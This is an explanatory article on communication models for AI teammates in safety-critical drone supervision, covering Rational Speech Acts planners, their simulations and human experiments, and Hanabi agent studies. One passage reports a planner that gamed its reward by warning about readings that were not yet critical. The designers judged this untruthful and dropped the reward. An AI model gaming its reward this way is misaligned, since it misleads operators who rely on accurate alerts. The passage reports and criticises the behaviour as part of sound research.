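# Hand-built and neural communication models for AI teammates in safety-critical work

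## What is the choice between hand-built and neural communication?

People who oversee drone fleets, power grids or air traffic work with software that monitors the same data and alerts them to what needs attention. Engineers call such software an AI teammate when they expect it to help actively, for instance by anticipating what a person will need to know. An AI teammate must select what to tell its human partner, how to word it and when to send it. Designers can produce these messages in two broad ways. In the hand-built approach, they write an explicit model of the task, the world and the listener, add a fixed vocabulary, and have a program compute the best message. Anyone can inspect the model's goals, beliefs, words and penalties one by one. In the neural approach, they train a neural network on data to produce the messages, so nobody has written its behaviour down as rules. Hybrid systems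 combine the two.

An operator oversees four firefighting drones. Drone 2 meets high wind, and shortly afterwards drone 3 is about to lose its battery. Das, Duff and colleagues (2025), in *Planning Ahead with RSA*, study scenes like this in a simulation with episodes of seven time steps. A full sentence such as "Drone 4 battery level is low" takes three steps, "Battery" alone takes two and a beep takes one. No message can start while another is playing, so two full sentences take six steps. A full sentence about the wind is clear but delays the battery warning. A beep leaves plenty of time but does not identify which of the 24 readings, six per drone, it refers to.

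The right choice depends on what the operator already expects. An operator who expects wind trouble on drone 2 will understand "wind speed" at once, and the assistant can move on to the battery. Without that expectation, an operator who heard the same two words would have to check all four drones.

A person's attention is limited, so a message that engages it leaves less for anything else, including the next message. A similar limit applies to how many machines one person can run. *UAV-SwarmAgent*, a 2026 system for commanding several drones in plain language, starts from an old finding about supervisory control that this number depends on how long a robot can go without attention compared with how long it takes to service. If each drone runs safely for a minute and then needs fifteen seconds of someone's time, one person can keep at most five going, and an alert that takes longer to understand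 lowers that number. Making alerts louder or more striking also carries a risk. Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, warn that strong cues can improve short-term performance while narrowing the operator's view to whatever the cue points at.

The alerts are meant to protect situation awareness, which is how accurately a person's beliefs match the current and future state of what they oversee. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses a definition by the researcher Mica Endsley, which has three levels. For example, a drone operator first perceives that a battery reads 12%, then comprehends that this is below the safe limit, then projects that the drone will not make it home. Endsley found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted how well people performed. Researchers often measure it by pausing the task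 and asking people questions. In *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality table for supervising drones, six expert pilots ran fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones and answered questions such as which buildings had drones working on them.

Human speakers deal with scarce attention by leaving things out. Pragmatics is the study of how people get from the literal meaning of words to what is meant in context. Fried, Tomlin and colleagues (2022), in *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*, give the example of a cook who asks for "the knife" in a kitchen with a butter knife, a bread knife and a steak knife. The helper looks at what is on the table and works out which one the cook wants. Listeners also reason about alternatives, the other things the speaker could have said. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that some are not, because the speaker could have said "all".

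The philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained this by treating talk as a cooperative activity. He proposed that people normally expect one another to follow four groups of maxims:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** try to say what is true, and do not say what you lack evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

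Grice illustrated the maxim of Quantity with someone mending a car who needs four screws and expects to receive four, rather than two or six. He was less sure about the part of the maxim that forbids saying too much, since doing so could be called "merely a waste of time". For the drone operator, wasted time is the main problem, because over-specification (giving more detail than the listener needs to identify what is meant) delays the next warning. The maxims can also conflict. Brevity and freedom from ambiguity both fall under Manner, but a beep is brief at the expense of being ambiguous. Grice relied on good sense to balance these demands, whereas a machine needs a procedure for doing so.

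### The candidates

The simplest procedure is a fixed alarm. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, built one as the comparison for an experiment with people. It gives every listener the same alerts, announcing each problem in full, in the order they arise, until it runs out of speaking time and can only beep. An engineer can refine this with other heuristics, such as announcing the most urgent problem first, but such rules usually don't depend on what the operator already knows.

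An explicit pragmatic model keeps an estimate of what the operator believes and predicts how they would interpret each possible message. It then picks the sequence of messages that would bring the operator's beliefs about the critical readings closest to the truth. Its designers write the lexicon, a finite list of messages with the facts each one can refer to, and note how long each message takes to say. Das and colleagues build such a model with Rational Speech Acts (RSA), a family of probabilistic models in which speaker and listener reason about each other's choices.

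A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error, keeping behaviour that earned a reward in training. It can treat the person as one more part of its environment, without separately modelling what that person believes. But reinforcement learning can also be combined with some modelling of the person. Das and colleagues point to a recent assistant by Klößner and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning and a simulation of the operator's gaze to decide what to highlight on a screen.

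Language models need no lexicon. They can describe a fault that no engineer thought to list, and they can adjust the wording to a description of the listener. Most drone work so far, however, uses them to carry instructions from the person to the machines. *UAV-SwarmAgent* turns one instruction into a mission for several drones, and its tests covered 255 simulated missions with three models. No operators took part, and the paper presents its conclusions about operators as hypotheses.

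Hybrid systems combine neural models with hand-written rules. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a speech recogniser transcribes what the operator said and a small language model classifies it as one of 13 permitted actions, such as inspect, land or abort. The model also identifies the drone or team and gives a confidence score. Hand-written rules then reject any action that the drone cannot perform in its present state, and ask the operator to confirm or repeat the command when confidence is low. Critical commands, such as abort, need confirmation however high the score.

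The language model makes many mistakes that the rules need to catch. With synthetic speech and clean audio, it got both the action and the drone right in about 70% of commands, and this fell to about 63% with added noise. Because the confidence score comes from the language model itself, a wrong command with a high score can still get through if it is valid and not critical.

Merritt and colleagues divide the work between hand-built and neural parts differently. In their prototype, several language-model agents break a spoken command into steps, ordinary software does the geometry and flight planning, and the operator previews and approves any flight. Afterwards, another language-model agent writes a short summary of what happened. This summary is fully neural communication, and the operator may well rely on it when giving the next command.

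### Interpretable, predictable, correct

People who compare hand-built and neural communication models tend to conflate interpretability, predictability and correctness, though each can occur without the other two. A model is interpretable when someone can read the reasons for an output from its parts. An agent is predictable when its behaviour matches what its human partner expects. A message is correct when it is true and is the one the situation called for. The National Academies quote a standard definition of transparency, "the understandability and predictability of the system", which combines the first two properties and omits correctness.

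*Interpretable only.* While developing their planner, Das and colleagues tried a reward that counted how far each message shifted the operator's beliefs towards the truth about critical readings. The formula fits on one line. When they looked through a dozen trial runs, they found the planner alerting the operator to readings that were not yet critical, because this raised its later score. They called this gaming, judged it untruthful, and dropped the formula. The reward was fully open to inspection, and it still produced behaviour that its designers neither expected nor wanted. (The line is a fine one. The reward they kept also leads to early warnings in crowded scenes, and there they count these as a strength.)

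A model can be predictable without being interpretable or accurate. For example, a neural network that watches the video feeds might falsely report a rotor fault whenever a drone banks against a low sun. Nobody can find the reason by inspecting its weights, but by the second evening the crew knows exactly when the false warning will come.

A language model's messages can be correct without being predictable or traceable to a reason. For example, a model might meet the same failing battery on two different shifts. On one it tells the operator that drone 3 has two minutes of charge left, and on the other it says to bring drone 3 home now. Both messages are right, but the operator could not have foreseen which would come, and nobody can trace the difference to a reason. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) explains why this kind of variation is hard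 to remove. Even with the model's randomness set to zero, an agent's actions change its surroundings, so two runs of the same task can diverge. This does not depend on the model being weak, so the stronger models of 2026 may still have the problem.

Real systems usually have a mixture of strengths and weaknesses. The fixed alarm in the 2026 experiment was interpretable and highly predictable, but it announced none of the 332 problems that arose late in a scene because it had already used up its speaking time. The pragmatic planner announced 83% of the late problems its own users faced.

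The planner has a different problem. It may report the same fault as "drone 3, battery low" one time and "battery low" another, because its estimate of what the operator knows has changed. An engineer who can inspect the model can explain the difference, but the operator hears only the words and may not anticipate the change.

It therefore matters who interprets the model and when. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, could print the chain of rules behind its advice. According to the National Academies, these traces improved trust and insight but were unsatisfactory as explanations for people. The committee thinks that people under time pressure decide mainly from what a display shows them at that moment, and that explanations mostly improve their understanding for later occasions. If so, an inspectable planner mainly helps the engineers who check it before a flight and the investigators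 who examine it afterward. I would not count on it helping the operator while two drones are in trouble.

### The claim

Das and colleagues firmly favor the hand-built approach. They argue that effective human-AI systems rest on explicit, structured models of the task, the world and the human partner, and that these models allow cooperation to be designed in. In agents built on heuristics or purely on data, they say, cooperation is only a "brittle, emergent property". They also claim that explicit models are more reliable and predictable than neural models, whose reasoning is often opaque.

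"By design" is easier to defend as a claim that designers can find and change the part responsible when an explicit model misbehaves than as a claim that such a model guarantees cooperative behaviour. The discarded reward formula is a counterexample to the stronger claim. Das and colleagues were able to correct the fault after a dozen trials, but in a trained network they would have had no single line to replace.

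Their 2025 study tested only part of the claim. It compared the full planner with three reduced versions across 800 simulated scenarios. The full version did best, which supports planning ahead and modelling the individual listener. The study did not include a neural system, and the planner had perfect knowledge of the simulated operator's awareness and of what would happen next.

In the 2026 experiment, Das and colleagues tested the same planner with 114 participants, who each watched four drones. Those with the planner caught 85.8% of the critical problems, compared with 78.5% for those with the fixed alarm. This supports the half of the claim about heuristics, at least for heuristics as simple as this one. But a briefing before each scene controlled what participants had been told, so the planner's model of them was guaranteed to be accurate. The experiment also again included no language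 model, so it doesn't support the half of the claim about data-driven agents.

Das and colleagues acknowledge that having to craft the lexicon by hand is a drawback. A fault that nobody listed has no message of its own. They propose a hybrid in which RSA keeps the reasoning about the listener and a neural model supplies more of the language. This is attractive, but the planner can predict how an operator will interpret "battery low" only because the lexicon records which readings those words can refer to and how long they take to say. If a language model coins a new phrase, something has to supply the same information about it.

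## How does a hand-built model decide what to say and when?

A lexicon records which facts each message can refer to, but not which of those facts a particular operator will think of on hearing it. Das and colleagues predict this with Rational Speech Acts, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012 to model a game in which one player describes an object with a single word and the other tries to pick it out. Each player reasons about the other's reasoning, which could continue forever, so the modeller starts from someone who considers only what the words mean.

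In the drone system, that starting point is a literal speaker (S0). The AI assistant is the pragmatic speaker (S2), and its model of the operator is the listener (L1). S2 chooses messages by predicting how L1 will interpret them. L1 interprets them as if they came from S0, which sends no messages itself.

A small example has three facts that an assistant might need to convey:

- **p1:** drone 4's battery is low.
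- **p2:** drone 3's battery is low.
- **p3:** drone 4 faces high wind.

The lexicon has five messages. Three are full messages, one for each fact. The other two are "Battery", which can refer to p1 or p2, and a beep, which can refer to any of the three facts.

### The three layers

The literal speaker picks at random among the messages that fit the fact. For every message u that can refer to a fact p,

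$$S_0(u \mid p) = \frac{1}{\text{number of messages that can refer to } p}$$

and for every other message the probability is zero. Three messages fit p1, namely "Drone 4 battery", "Battery" and the beep, so S0 uses each a third of the time. The same goes for p2. Only two messages fit p3, so S0 uses each of them half the time. (One can also read the formula that Das and colleagues print as favouring specific messages, which would turn the 0.76 below into 0.77.)

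The listener works backwards from the message to the fact, using Bayes' rule:

$$L_1(p \mid u) = \frac{S_0(u \mid p)\,P(p)}{\sum_{p'} S_0(u \mid p')\,P(p')}$$

Here P(p) is the prior, or how strongly the operator expected the message to be about p before hearing it. An unprepared operator gives each fact a prior of one third. On hearing "Battery", this operator gives p1 and p2 a probability of 0.5 each. After a beep, the operator gives each battery fact 0.29 and the wind 0.43. The wind is more probable because this lexicon has fewer ways to mention it, so a literal speaker with a wind problem beeps more often. Adding a short message, "Wind", would remove the difference. Lexicon writers should watch for this, because the number of ways to mention one fact can change how the modelled operator interprets a vague message about something else.

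A prepared operator has heard in a briefing that drone 4's battery may fail, and gives p1 a prior of 0.8 and the other two facts 0.1 each. For this operator, "Battery" points to p1 with probability

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.8}{\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.1} \approx 0.89$$

and even a beep points to p1 with probability 0.76. The words have the same literal meaning for both operators, and the prior does all the extra work.

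The pragmatic speaker gives each message a score, which is higher the more likely the listener is to arrive at the right fact, and lower the more the message costs to say:

$$U(u; p) = \log L_1(p \mid u) - C(u)$$

The logarithm of the probability that the listener understands a message is zero if understanding is certain and negative otherwise. For the prepared operator, it is 0 for the full message, −0.12 for "Battery" and −0.27 for the beep. If these messages take three, two and one time steps, the full message scores best with a penalty of 0.10 per step, "Battery" with 0.13 and the beep with 0.20. The unprepared operator should get the full message at all three penalties.

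An engineer would have to choose the size of the communication penalty. Das and colleagues found no sensible value, because the rewards in their simulation varied too much from scene to scene for one penalty to suit them all. They dropped the penalty and made longer messages take more time instead.

### How much reasoning does the modelled operator do?

Most RSA models start with the listener. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) works through the standard version with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each of the two blue objects a probability of one half. A speaker who wants to pick out the blue circle predicts this and chooses "circle" twice as often as "blue". For the blue square, "blue" and "square" work equally well, so the speaker uses each half the time.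 A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" reasons that a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle", and so gives the blue square a probability of 0.6.

The operator in the drone model doesn't reason this way. A literal speaker is as likely to call the circle "blue" as "circle", so a listener who expects a literal speaker stays at 50:50. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, treats both starting points as acceptable, but *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning* (2023) notes that a listener who reasons about a literal speaker can draw the simpler inferences from alternatives but not the more complex ones.

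In the drone simulation, even the simpler inferences disappear. Each of the 24 readings has the same kinds of message available, from a full sentence down to a beep, so S0 is equally likely to use a given vague message for any reading it fits. Those equal probabilities cancel out of the L1 equation, leaving only literal meaning weighted by the operator's expectations, with no reasoning about what else the assistant could have said.

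The simpler listener looks like a reasonable default. Das and colleagues' operator is essentially the baseline that Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) tested in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, which uses only literal meaning and prior expectations. Across three new experiments, RSA predicted listeners' choices no better than this baseline. Frank and Goodman's original model had matched people's choices almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99, but Sikos and colleagues point out that only about 17% of the trials could reveal a preference based on the speaker's alternatives. In many of the others, the word fitted a single object anyway. A trained crew might well reason further than the people Sikos and colleagues studied, who played one-shot web games and had little reason to think hard about the speaker.

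People use their expectations to interpret a machine's alerts. Das and colleagues tested this in their later experiment by asking participants before each scene whether each reading would become critical (no, maybe or yes). When an alert could refer to several readings, each step up that scale raised by 58% the odds that a participant would click that reading first, even after allowing for the number on display.

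Scontras and colleagues rewrite the standard speaker formula as a product of truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner. But basic RSA takes the fact to be communicated as given and finds words for it, one message at a time. An assistant with three failing drones also has to choose which fact to mention and consider how that choice will affect the next message.

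### Adding beliefs, rewards and time

Das and colleagues extend RSA with a chain of simple steps. The first converts the listener's interpretation into attention. If the operator interprets "Battery" as drone 4's battery with probability 0.89, they give that reading 0.89 of their attention and drone 3's battery the other 0.11. Das and colleagues also tried giving all the attention to the most likely reading, but dropped this because the modelled operator then learned nothing about the less likely one.

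Attention then changes belief. For each reading,

$$b_t = a \cdot \text{truth} + (1 - a) \cdot b_{t-1}$$

where b is the operator's belief about the reading's value, a is the attention it receives, and "truth" puts all the probability on its actual value at that moment. The message works by drawing the operator's eyes to the display. To the extent that the operator looks, they see the correct value, and otherwise they keep their old belief. The new belief then feeds into the prior for interpreting the next message.

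Suppose each reading in the example is either fine or in trouble, and the operator's expectations are proportional to how strongly they believe each reading is in trouble. Drone 4's battery is in fact low, and the prepared operator starts with a belief of 0.8 that it is. After the message "Battery", this belief rises to 0.89 × 1 + 0.11 × 0.8, or about 0.98. The unprepared operator starts at 0.1 for every reading and reaches only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

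| Message | Time steps | Attention to drone 4's battery: unprepared | Attention: prepared | Belief that it is low afterwards: unprepared | Belief afterwards: prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Drone 4 battery" | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Battery" | 2 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Beep | 1 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

The reward is what tells the planner which facts matter. At each time step, it adds up how strongly the operator believes the true value of every reading that is critical at that moment:

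$$R_t = \sum_{p \text{ critical at } t} b_t(p)(\text{true value})$$

If the operator is certain about two critical readings in a step, the planner gets two points for that step. Points accumulate across steps, so an early warning keeps adding to the total until the end of the scene. The planner gets no points for readings that aren't critical, however well the operator understands them.

Finally, messages take time. A three-step sentence changes the operator's belief in its first step, then blocks other messages for two more steps while the operator learns nothing new. An assistant that looks only one step ahead doesn't account for this delay. It compares 1.00, 0.98 and 0.95 in the table and picks the full sentence, however well prepared the operator is. It uses short messages mainly when too little time remains for a long one.

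An assistant that plans ahead compares whole sequences of messages. Suppose a scene lasts six steps, drone 4's battery is low throughout, and the wind becomes dangerous at step 3. If the assistant gives both warnings as full sentences, the battery warning starts at step 1 and the wind warning at step 4. The assistant earns six points for the battery. For the wind, it earns 0.1 at step 3, when neither operator expects the danger, and a total of three points over steps 4 to 6. Its total score is 9.1 with either operator.

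The alternative is to say "Battery" first and start the full wind warning at step 3. With the prepared operator, this scores 0.98 × 6 for the battery plus 4 for the wind, or about 9.87. With the unprepared operator, it scores 7.3 because they are never sure which battery is low. So the planner should be brief with the prepared operator and explicit with the unprepared one.

The planner finds the shorter sequence only if it looks ahead and has an accurate model of the operator. A planner that looked ahead but treated every operator as unprepared would say both sentences in full. So would one that treated the operator as prepared but looked only one step ahead.

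The search can also produce odd results. For the prepared operator, two beeps followed by the wind warning score 9.91, slightly more than "Battery" does. The modelled operator learns something from each beep and never finds beeping annoying. A beep is unusually informative when there are only three facts, and would be far less so with 24 readings. Still, nothing in the reward discourages the planner from beeping twice.

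In Das and colleagues' model, the planner tries every permitted sequence and takes the one with the highest total. If the lexicon has a full sentence for each of the 24 readings, a short message for each drone and each attribute, a beep, and silence, about 42,000 sequences fit exactly into seven steps. Over three billion fit exactly into fourteen steps, so a longer plan would need an approximate search, which Das and colleagues suggest as future work.

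Once the planner has its sequence, it follows that sequence to the end. It keeps a running estimate of the operator's beliefs using the equations above, without observing the operator. If the operator sneezes and misses the word "battery", the planner continues as if they had heard it.

### The 800 scenes

Das and colleagues simulated 800 scenes, each with two, three or four readings that became critical. The first became critical within the first three steps, and the others followed at intervals of zero to three steps. The simulated operators' initial beliefs about the critical readings were 10%, 25%, 50% or 80% accurate, and the operators had either a good or a poor idea of everything else.

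Each scene ran with four versions of the assistant:

- **The basic version** looks one step ahead and assumes an operator with no particular expectations.
- **The version with user beliefs** also looks one step ahead, but uses the individual operator's expectations.
- **The version with planning** compares whole sequences, but assumes the generic operator.
- **The full version** compares whole sequences and uses the individual operator's expectations.

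The full version earned the most reward. In a regression across all the scenes, planning had a coefficient of 0.31 and modelling the operator's beliefs had one of 0.22, each with a standard error of 0.02. Having both added another 0.05, which is small but statistically reliable and fits the worked example. The advantage was largest when many readings became critical or when they did so close together. Modelling the operator's beliefs helped most when the operator already knew a lot, because the planner could then save time with short messages.

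The versions also differed in the kinds of message they sent. The two that looked one step ahead used full sentences most often. The full version mixed full sentences, short messages and beeps more than any other, and used fewer full sentences when the operator started with higher awareness.

Scenario C, one of the four that Das and colleagues print, shows how this works. Drone 1's battery becomes critical at step 1, followed by drone 2's rotor at step 2, its altitude at step 3 and its no-fly zone reading at step 4. The basic version says "D1 Battery", then "D2 Altitude", then beeps, without ever naming the rotor. The full version says "Battery", then "D2 Rotor", then "Altitude". Short messages are enough for the battery and altitude because the operator already has a good idea of those problems, and this leaves time to name the rotor. Neither version names the no-fly zone. The reward is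 13.74 for the basic version and 19.08 for the full version. If readings stay critical once they become so, no sequence could earn more than 22, so the basic version gets 62% of the maximum and the full version 87%.

Das and colleagues selected scenario C to illustrate the model's strengths, so its gain of 5.34 points shouldn't be taken as typical. They give no unit for the regression coefficients. If the coefficients are in points of reward, the average gains from planning and user beliefs are well under one point each, which is small compared with the totals of 5 to 19 in the printed scenes. If Das and colleagues first rescaled the rewards to standard deviations, a coefficient of 0.31 is a more substantial effect.

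In scenario D, knowing the operator improves the choice of what to announce but doesn't shorten any message. Three readings become critical at once, and both the basic and the full version have time for two full sentences. The basic version announces drone 1's battery and wind speed. The full version starts with drone 3's altitude, which the operator doesn't expect, then gives the battery. The full version's reward is 13.47, against 8.98 for the basic version.

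The study also measured the delay before the first useful alert about each unexpected problem. The full version had the shortest delays, followed by the version with user beliefs alone. Das and colleagues add that only the full version significantly favoured problems the operator didn't know about over ones they did. The 95% confidence interval for that preference was 0.02 to 0.13 for the full version and −0.04 to 0.06 for the version with user beliefs alone. But the direct comparison between the two versions was not significant (p = 0.12), so the study doesn't establish that planning adds anything to this preference.

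### Could the full planner have lost?

Das and colleagues compare the versions of the planner on total reward, which is also what the full planner maximizes. The full planner tries every permitted sequence, including any that a simpler version would choose, and picks the one with the highest total reward. Provided that the study scores every version against the same simulated operator, a simpler version can therefore tie with the full planner in a given scene but can never beat it.

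The researchers searched exhaustively to find the best possible reward in each scene, so that the limits of an approximate search wouldn't distort the comparison between planning and looking one step ahead. A tie would also have been informative, because it would have shown that planning was unnecessary. The study measures the size of planning's advantage and the conditions in which it is largest.

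The size of the benefit depends on the scenes, which the designers chose. Every scene has at least two problems within seven steps. On a real shift, an operator might watch four healthy drones for an hour, and saving two seconds per message would then be of no use. The very small p-values don't measure the size of the benefit, because they shrink as the designers run more simulations. Estimating the benefit in practice would require knowing how often problems occur close together.

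The result on delay is more informative, because the full planner wasn't directly optimising delay and could have done worse on it than the alternatives. It still isn't independent of the reward, since early warnings earn points for longer, which favours short delays. The study also counts an alert as useful when the model expects it to move the operator's belief towards the truth, so the model's own equations determine when the warning has arrived.

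Fried and colleagues recommend evaluating a communication system with a listener model that differs from the system's own, and with people where possible. Here the simulated operator is the same model the planner uses. Das and colleagues describe an alternative in which old beliefs fade over time and the operator learns about critical readings at a different rate. They don't use it for planning because several of its parameters are hard to estimate, but they suggest using it to simulate operators in later evaluations. The existing planner could score lower than a simpler version when tested with that operator.

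The planner is assumed to have perfect knowledge of both the operator and the future. If it is wrong about what the operator knows, it may send a short message that the operator can't interpret, whereas a poor forecast may only lead it to save time that it never needs. In the six-step example, saying "Battery" to the prepared operator gains 0.77 points if the wind becomes dangerous and loses only 0.13 if it doesn't, so being brief is worthwhile whenever the chance of wind trouble is above about 15%. A rough forecast would be good enough for that decision, so assuming a known future may be less damaging than it seems. However, a poor forecast does little harm in this example because the prepared operator has little trouble with the short message.

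The simulation included no people and no neural model. The later experiment tested people, and the planner's advantage was largest under different conditions than in the simulation. It was largest when the briefing covered only a few of the coming problems, although Das and colleagues had predicted that well-briefed participants would benefit most. With the limited briefing, participants with the planner caught 86.0% of problems, against 74.5% for those with the fixed alarm. When the briefing covered most of the problems, the figures were 85.7% and 82.4%, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

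The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the simulation compared the planner with other RSA models, while the experiment compared it with the fixed alarm. The poorly briefed and well-briefed conditions also used different scenes, which may explain part of the pattern.

The alert schedules suggest another explanation. In seven of the ten scenes with a poor briefing, the planner used only full sentences and the occasional beep, much like the alarm, but differed in what it announced and when. In one of these scenes, three readings became critical at once, and the briefing had covered only drone 4's distance. The alarm used its second sentence to announce that distance, while the planner used both of its sentences for the two problems participants hadn't heard about. This is the same advantage as in scenario D. Knowing what the operator already expects seems to have helped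 mainly by keeping the assistant from repeating it, although the experiment wasn't designed to separate the effect of better choices from that of shorter messages.

The planner's reward counts accurate beliefs, which the experiment measured by asking participants after each scene which readings had become critical. Participants with the planner were not reliably more accurate than those with the alarm (difference in error −0.020, 95% confidence interval −0.089 to 0.048). They had caught more problems as they happened, so they must have known about many of them at the time. One participant said of the problems that "each one was forgotten as the next came up". The belief equation has no term for forgetting, and a warning keeps adding to the planner's reward until the end of the scene, whether or not a real operator would still remember it.

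## Do people find explicitly modelled teammates more predictable?

The case for answering yes rests on three premises: explicit rules produce regular behaviour, people can learn that behaviour, and teams work better and more safely when people have learned how their partner behaves. If any of these is false, readable rules may not help the operator much. For example, the drone planner follows its equations exactly, but its changes of wording can still surprise the operator.

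Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Two players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, running from 1 to 5. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees the partner's five cards but never their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names one colour or number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. There are ten possible hints, and the players may say nothing else. They share a pool of eight hints, which they refill mainly by discarding. If they play a card that doesn't fit, they lose one of their three lives, and losing the third ends the game. The maximum score is 25.

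Eight hints convey little information if each gives only a colour or a number, so good players ask why their partner chose this hint now. An operator makes the same kind of inference on hearing "battery".

### Regular behaviour that strangers can't follow

Developers often train Hanabi agents by self-play, in which an agent plays many games with copies of itself. The copies can settle on any code that works for them. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that means the partner should play the leftmost card, whatever its colour. Even if an agent follows a private convention like this consistently, the convention is useless to a partner who hasn't learned it.

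A game with ten levers shows why self-play produces such codes. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), two strangers each pick a lever and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points, so they would do better to choose the odd lever and score 0.9. Self-play never finds this answer, because copies trained together learn to pick the same one of the nine and score the full point.

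The same thing happens in Hanabi. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues) collected published scores for two-player games. An agent called SAD averaged 24.0 when paired with itself and 3.0 when paired with agents it hadn't met in training (cross-play). *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had already found that teams of separately trained agents scored barely above zero.

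Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, shuffles the labels during training so that the two copies see the colours under different names. A code that depends on "blue" then stops working, and the agents have to find a more robust one. This raised the cross-play score to 22.5. But a high cross-play score doesn't guarantee that an agent will play well with people. A version of SAD with an extra training task scored 21.1 in cross-play, but in a small test with human partners it scored only 9.2, against 15.8 for Other-Play.

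The first premise is therefore true of many rule-based agents, but it doesn't distinguish them from neural ones. A trained network is just as regular if it no longer changes and always takes its top-rated move. Explicit rules also don't guarantee regularity. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) includes a rule-based agent called RandomBot, which picks legal moves at random. Nobody can predict its next move, even though its only rule is easy to read.

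### Three rulebooks, one without a listener

The second premise, that people can learn regular behaviour, matters only if that behaviour is worth learning. In 2017 Markus Eger and colleagues paired people with three agents, each running on a short list of hand-written rules. Outer gives hints that tell its partner something new. Intentional, which they based on Grice's maxims, predicts what the person will do after each possible hint and picks the hint most likely to lead to the right action. Full does the same, and also interprets the person's hints as instructions to play or discard.

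Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, reanalysed 2,040 of these games, with 228 participants. For every card a person played, they calculated the chance of failure given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Suppose this information leaves eight equally likely possibilities for a card, three of which would fit the stacks. The card should then fail five times in eight. The convention gap is the average of these chances minus the failure rate that people actually had:

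$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{p}_i - \frac{\text{failed plays}}{N}$$

Here N is the number of cards played and $\hat{p}_i$ is the literal chance that card i fails. If the partner's choice of hints conveyed no information beyond the hints' literal content, the gap would approach zero over many games.

| Partner | Hinted cards that could be played at once | Failures expected from literal content | Actual failures by people |
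|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 43.5% | 40.6% | 34.4% |
| Intentional | 59.3% | 37.9% | 17.6% |
| Full | 57.4% | 38.5% | 14.4% |

People took similar literal risks with all three partners but failed about twice as often with Outer. All three agents were explicitly modelled, so explicitness can't account for the difference. Unlike the other two, Outer did not predict how the person would respond. Its hints even carried slightly more literal information, ruling out 39% of the remaining possibilities across a hand, compared with about 36% for the others.

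Participants may not have reasoned about intentions at all. They could have followed the easily learned rule of always playing the most recently hinted card. With Full, this rule would have failed 17.2% of the time, close to the actual 14.4%, compared with 39.8% for Outer. The rule works with Full because the agent has done the reasoning in advance.

Two people supplied 53% of the plays, but leaving them out hardly changes the contrast. Eger and colleagues also chose the partner at random for each game. Among the 64 people who played with both Intentional and Outer, 58 had a larger gap with Intentional.

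These games give the third premise its best support. Under the standard scoring rules, which give zero to a team that loses its third life, people averaged 2.9 points with Outer and 12.1 with Intentional. But the advantage is limited to hand-written rules that contain a model of the listener.

Claire Liang and colleagues built another agent on Grice's maxims in 2019. According to Fukushima and colleagues, 41% of the people paired with it thought it was human, compared with 24% for an agent that chose hints using a measure of uncertainty. These figures show how human the agent seemed, which isn't quite the same as how predictable it was. Both Gricean agents averaged about 15 points with people. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that pairs of people on a popular Hanabi site average 17.

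### Same score, different opinion

In 2021, Siu and colleagues compared a hand-written agent with a learned one. Each of 29 participants played three games with SmartBot, the strongest rule-based agent of the time, and three with Other-Play, the learned agent, without being told which was which. The researchers expected participants to do better with Other-Play and to prefer it.

Scores didn't reliably differ (p = 0.71), but participants clearly favoured SmartBot when they compared the two agents at the end. They trusted it more, understood it more, found it more reliable and thought it understood them better. They disagreed only about mental workload. Some who found Other-Play undemanding had given up on it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

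Scoring well with a teammate did little to make people prefer it. One participant scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed.

The ratings after each game are less clear-cut. The two agents didn't reliably differ on trust and reliability. On teamwork, comfort and understanding the agent's intentions, the difference came mainly from the 19 experienced players, who rated Other-Play much lower, while the ten less experienced players rated the agents about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar style of play prevents experts from recognising familiar situations, which they rely on. This matters for control rooms because the first users there are likely to be experts.

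The experiment provides little evidence about whether people can learn a partner's habits. Scores rose from the first set of games to the second, but participants played the second set with the other agent, so they had probably learned the game or the interface. Improvement within a set, which could reflect participants getting used to one partner, fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

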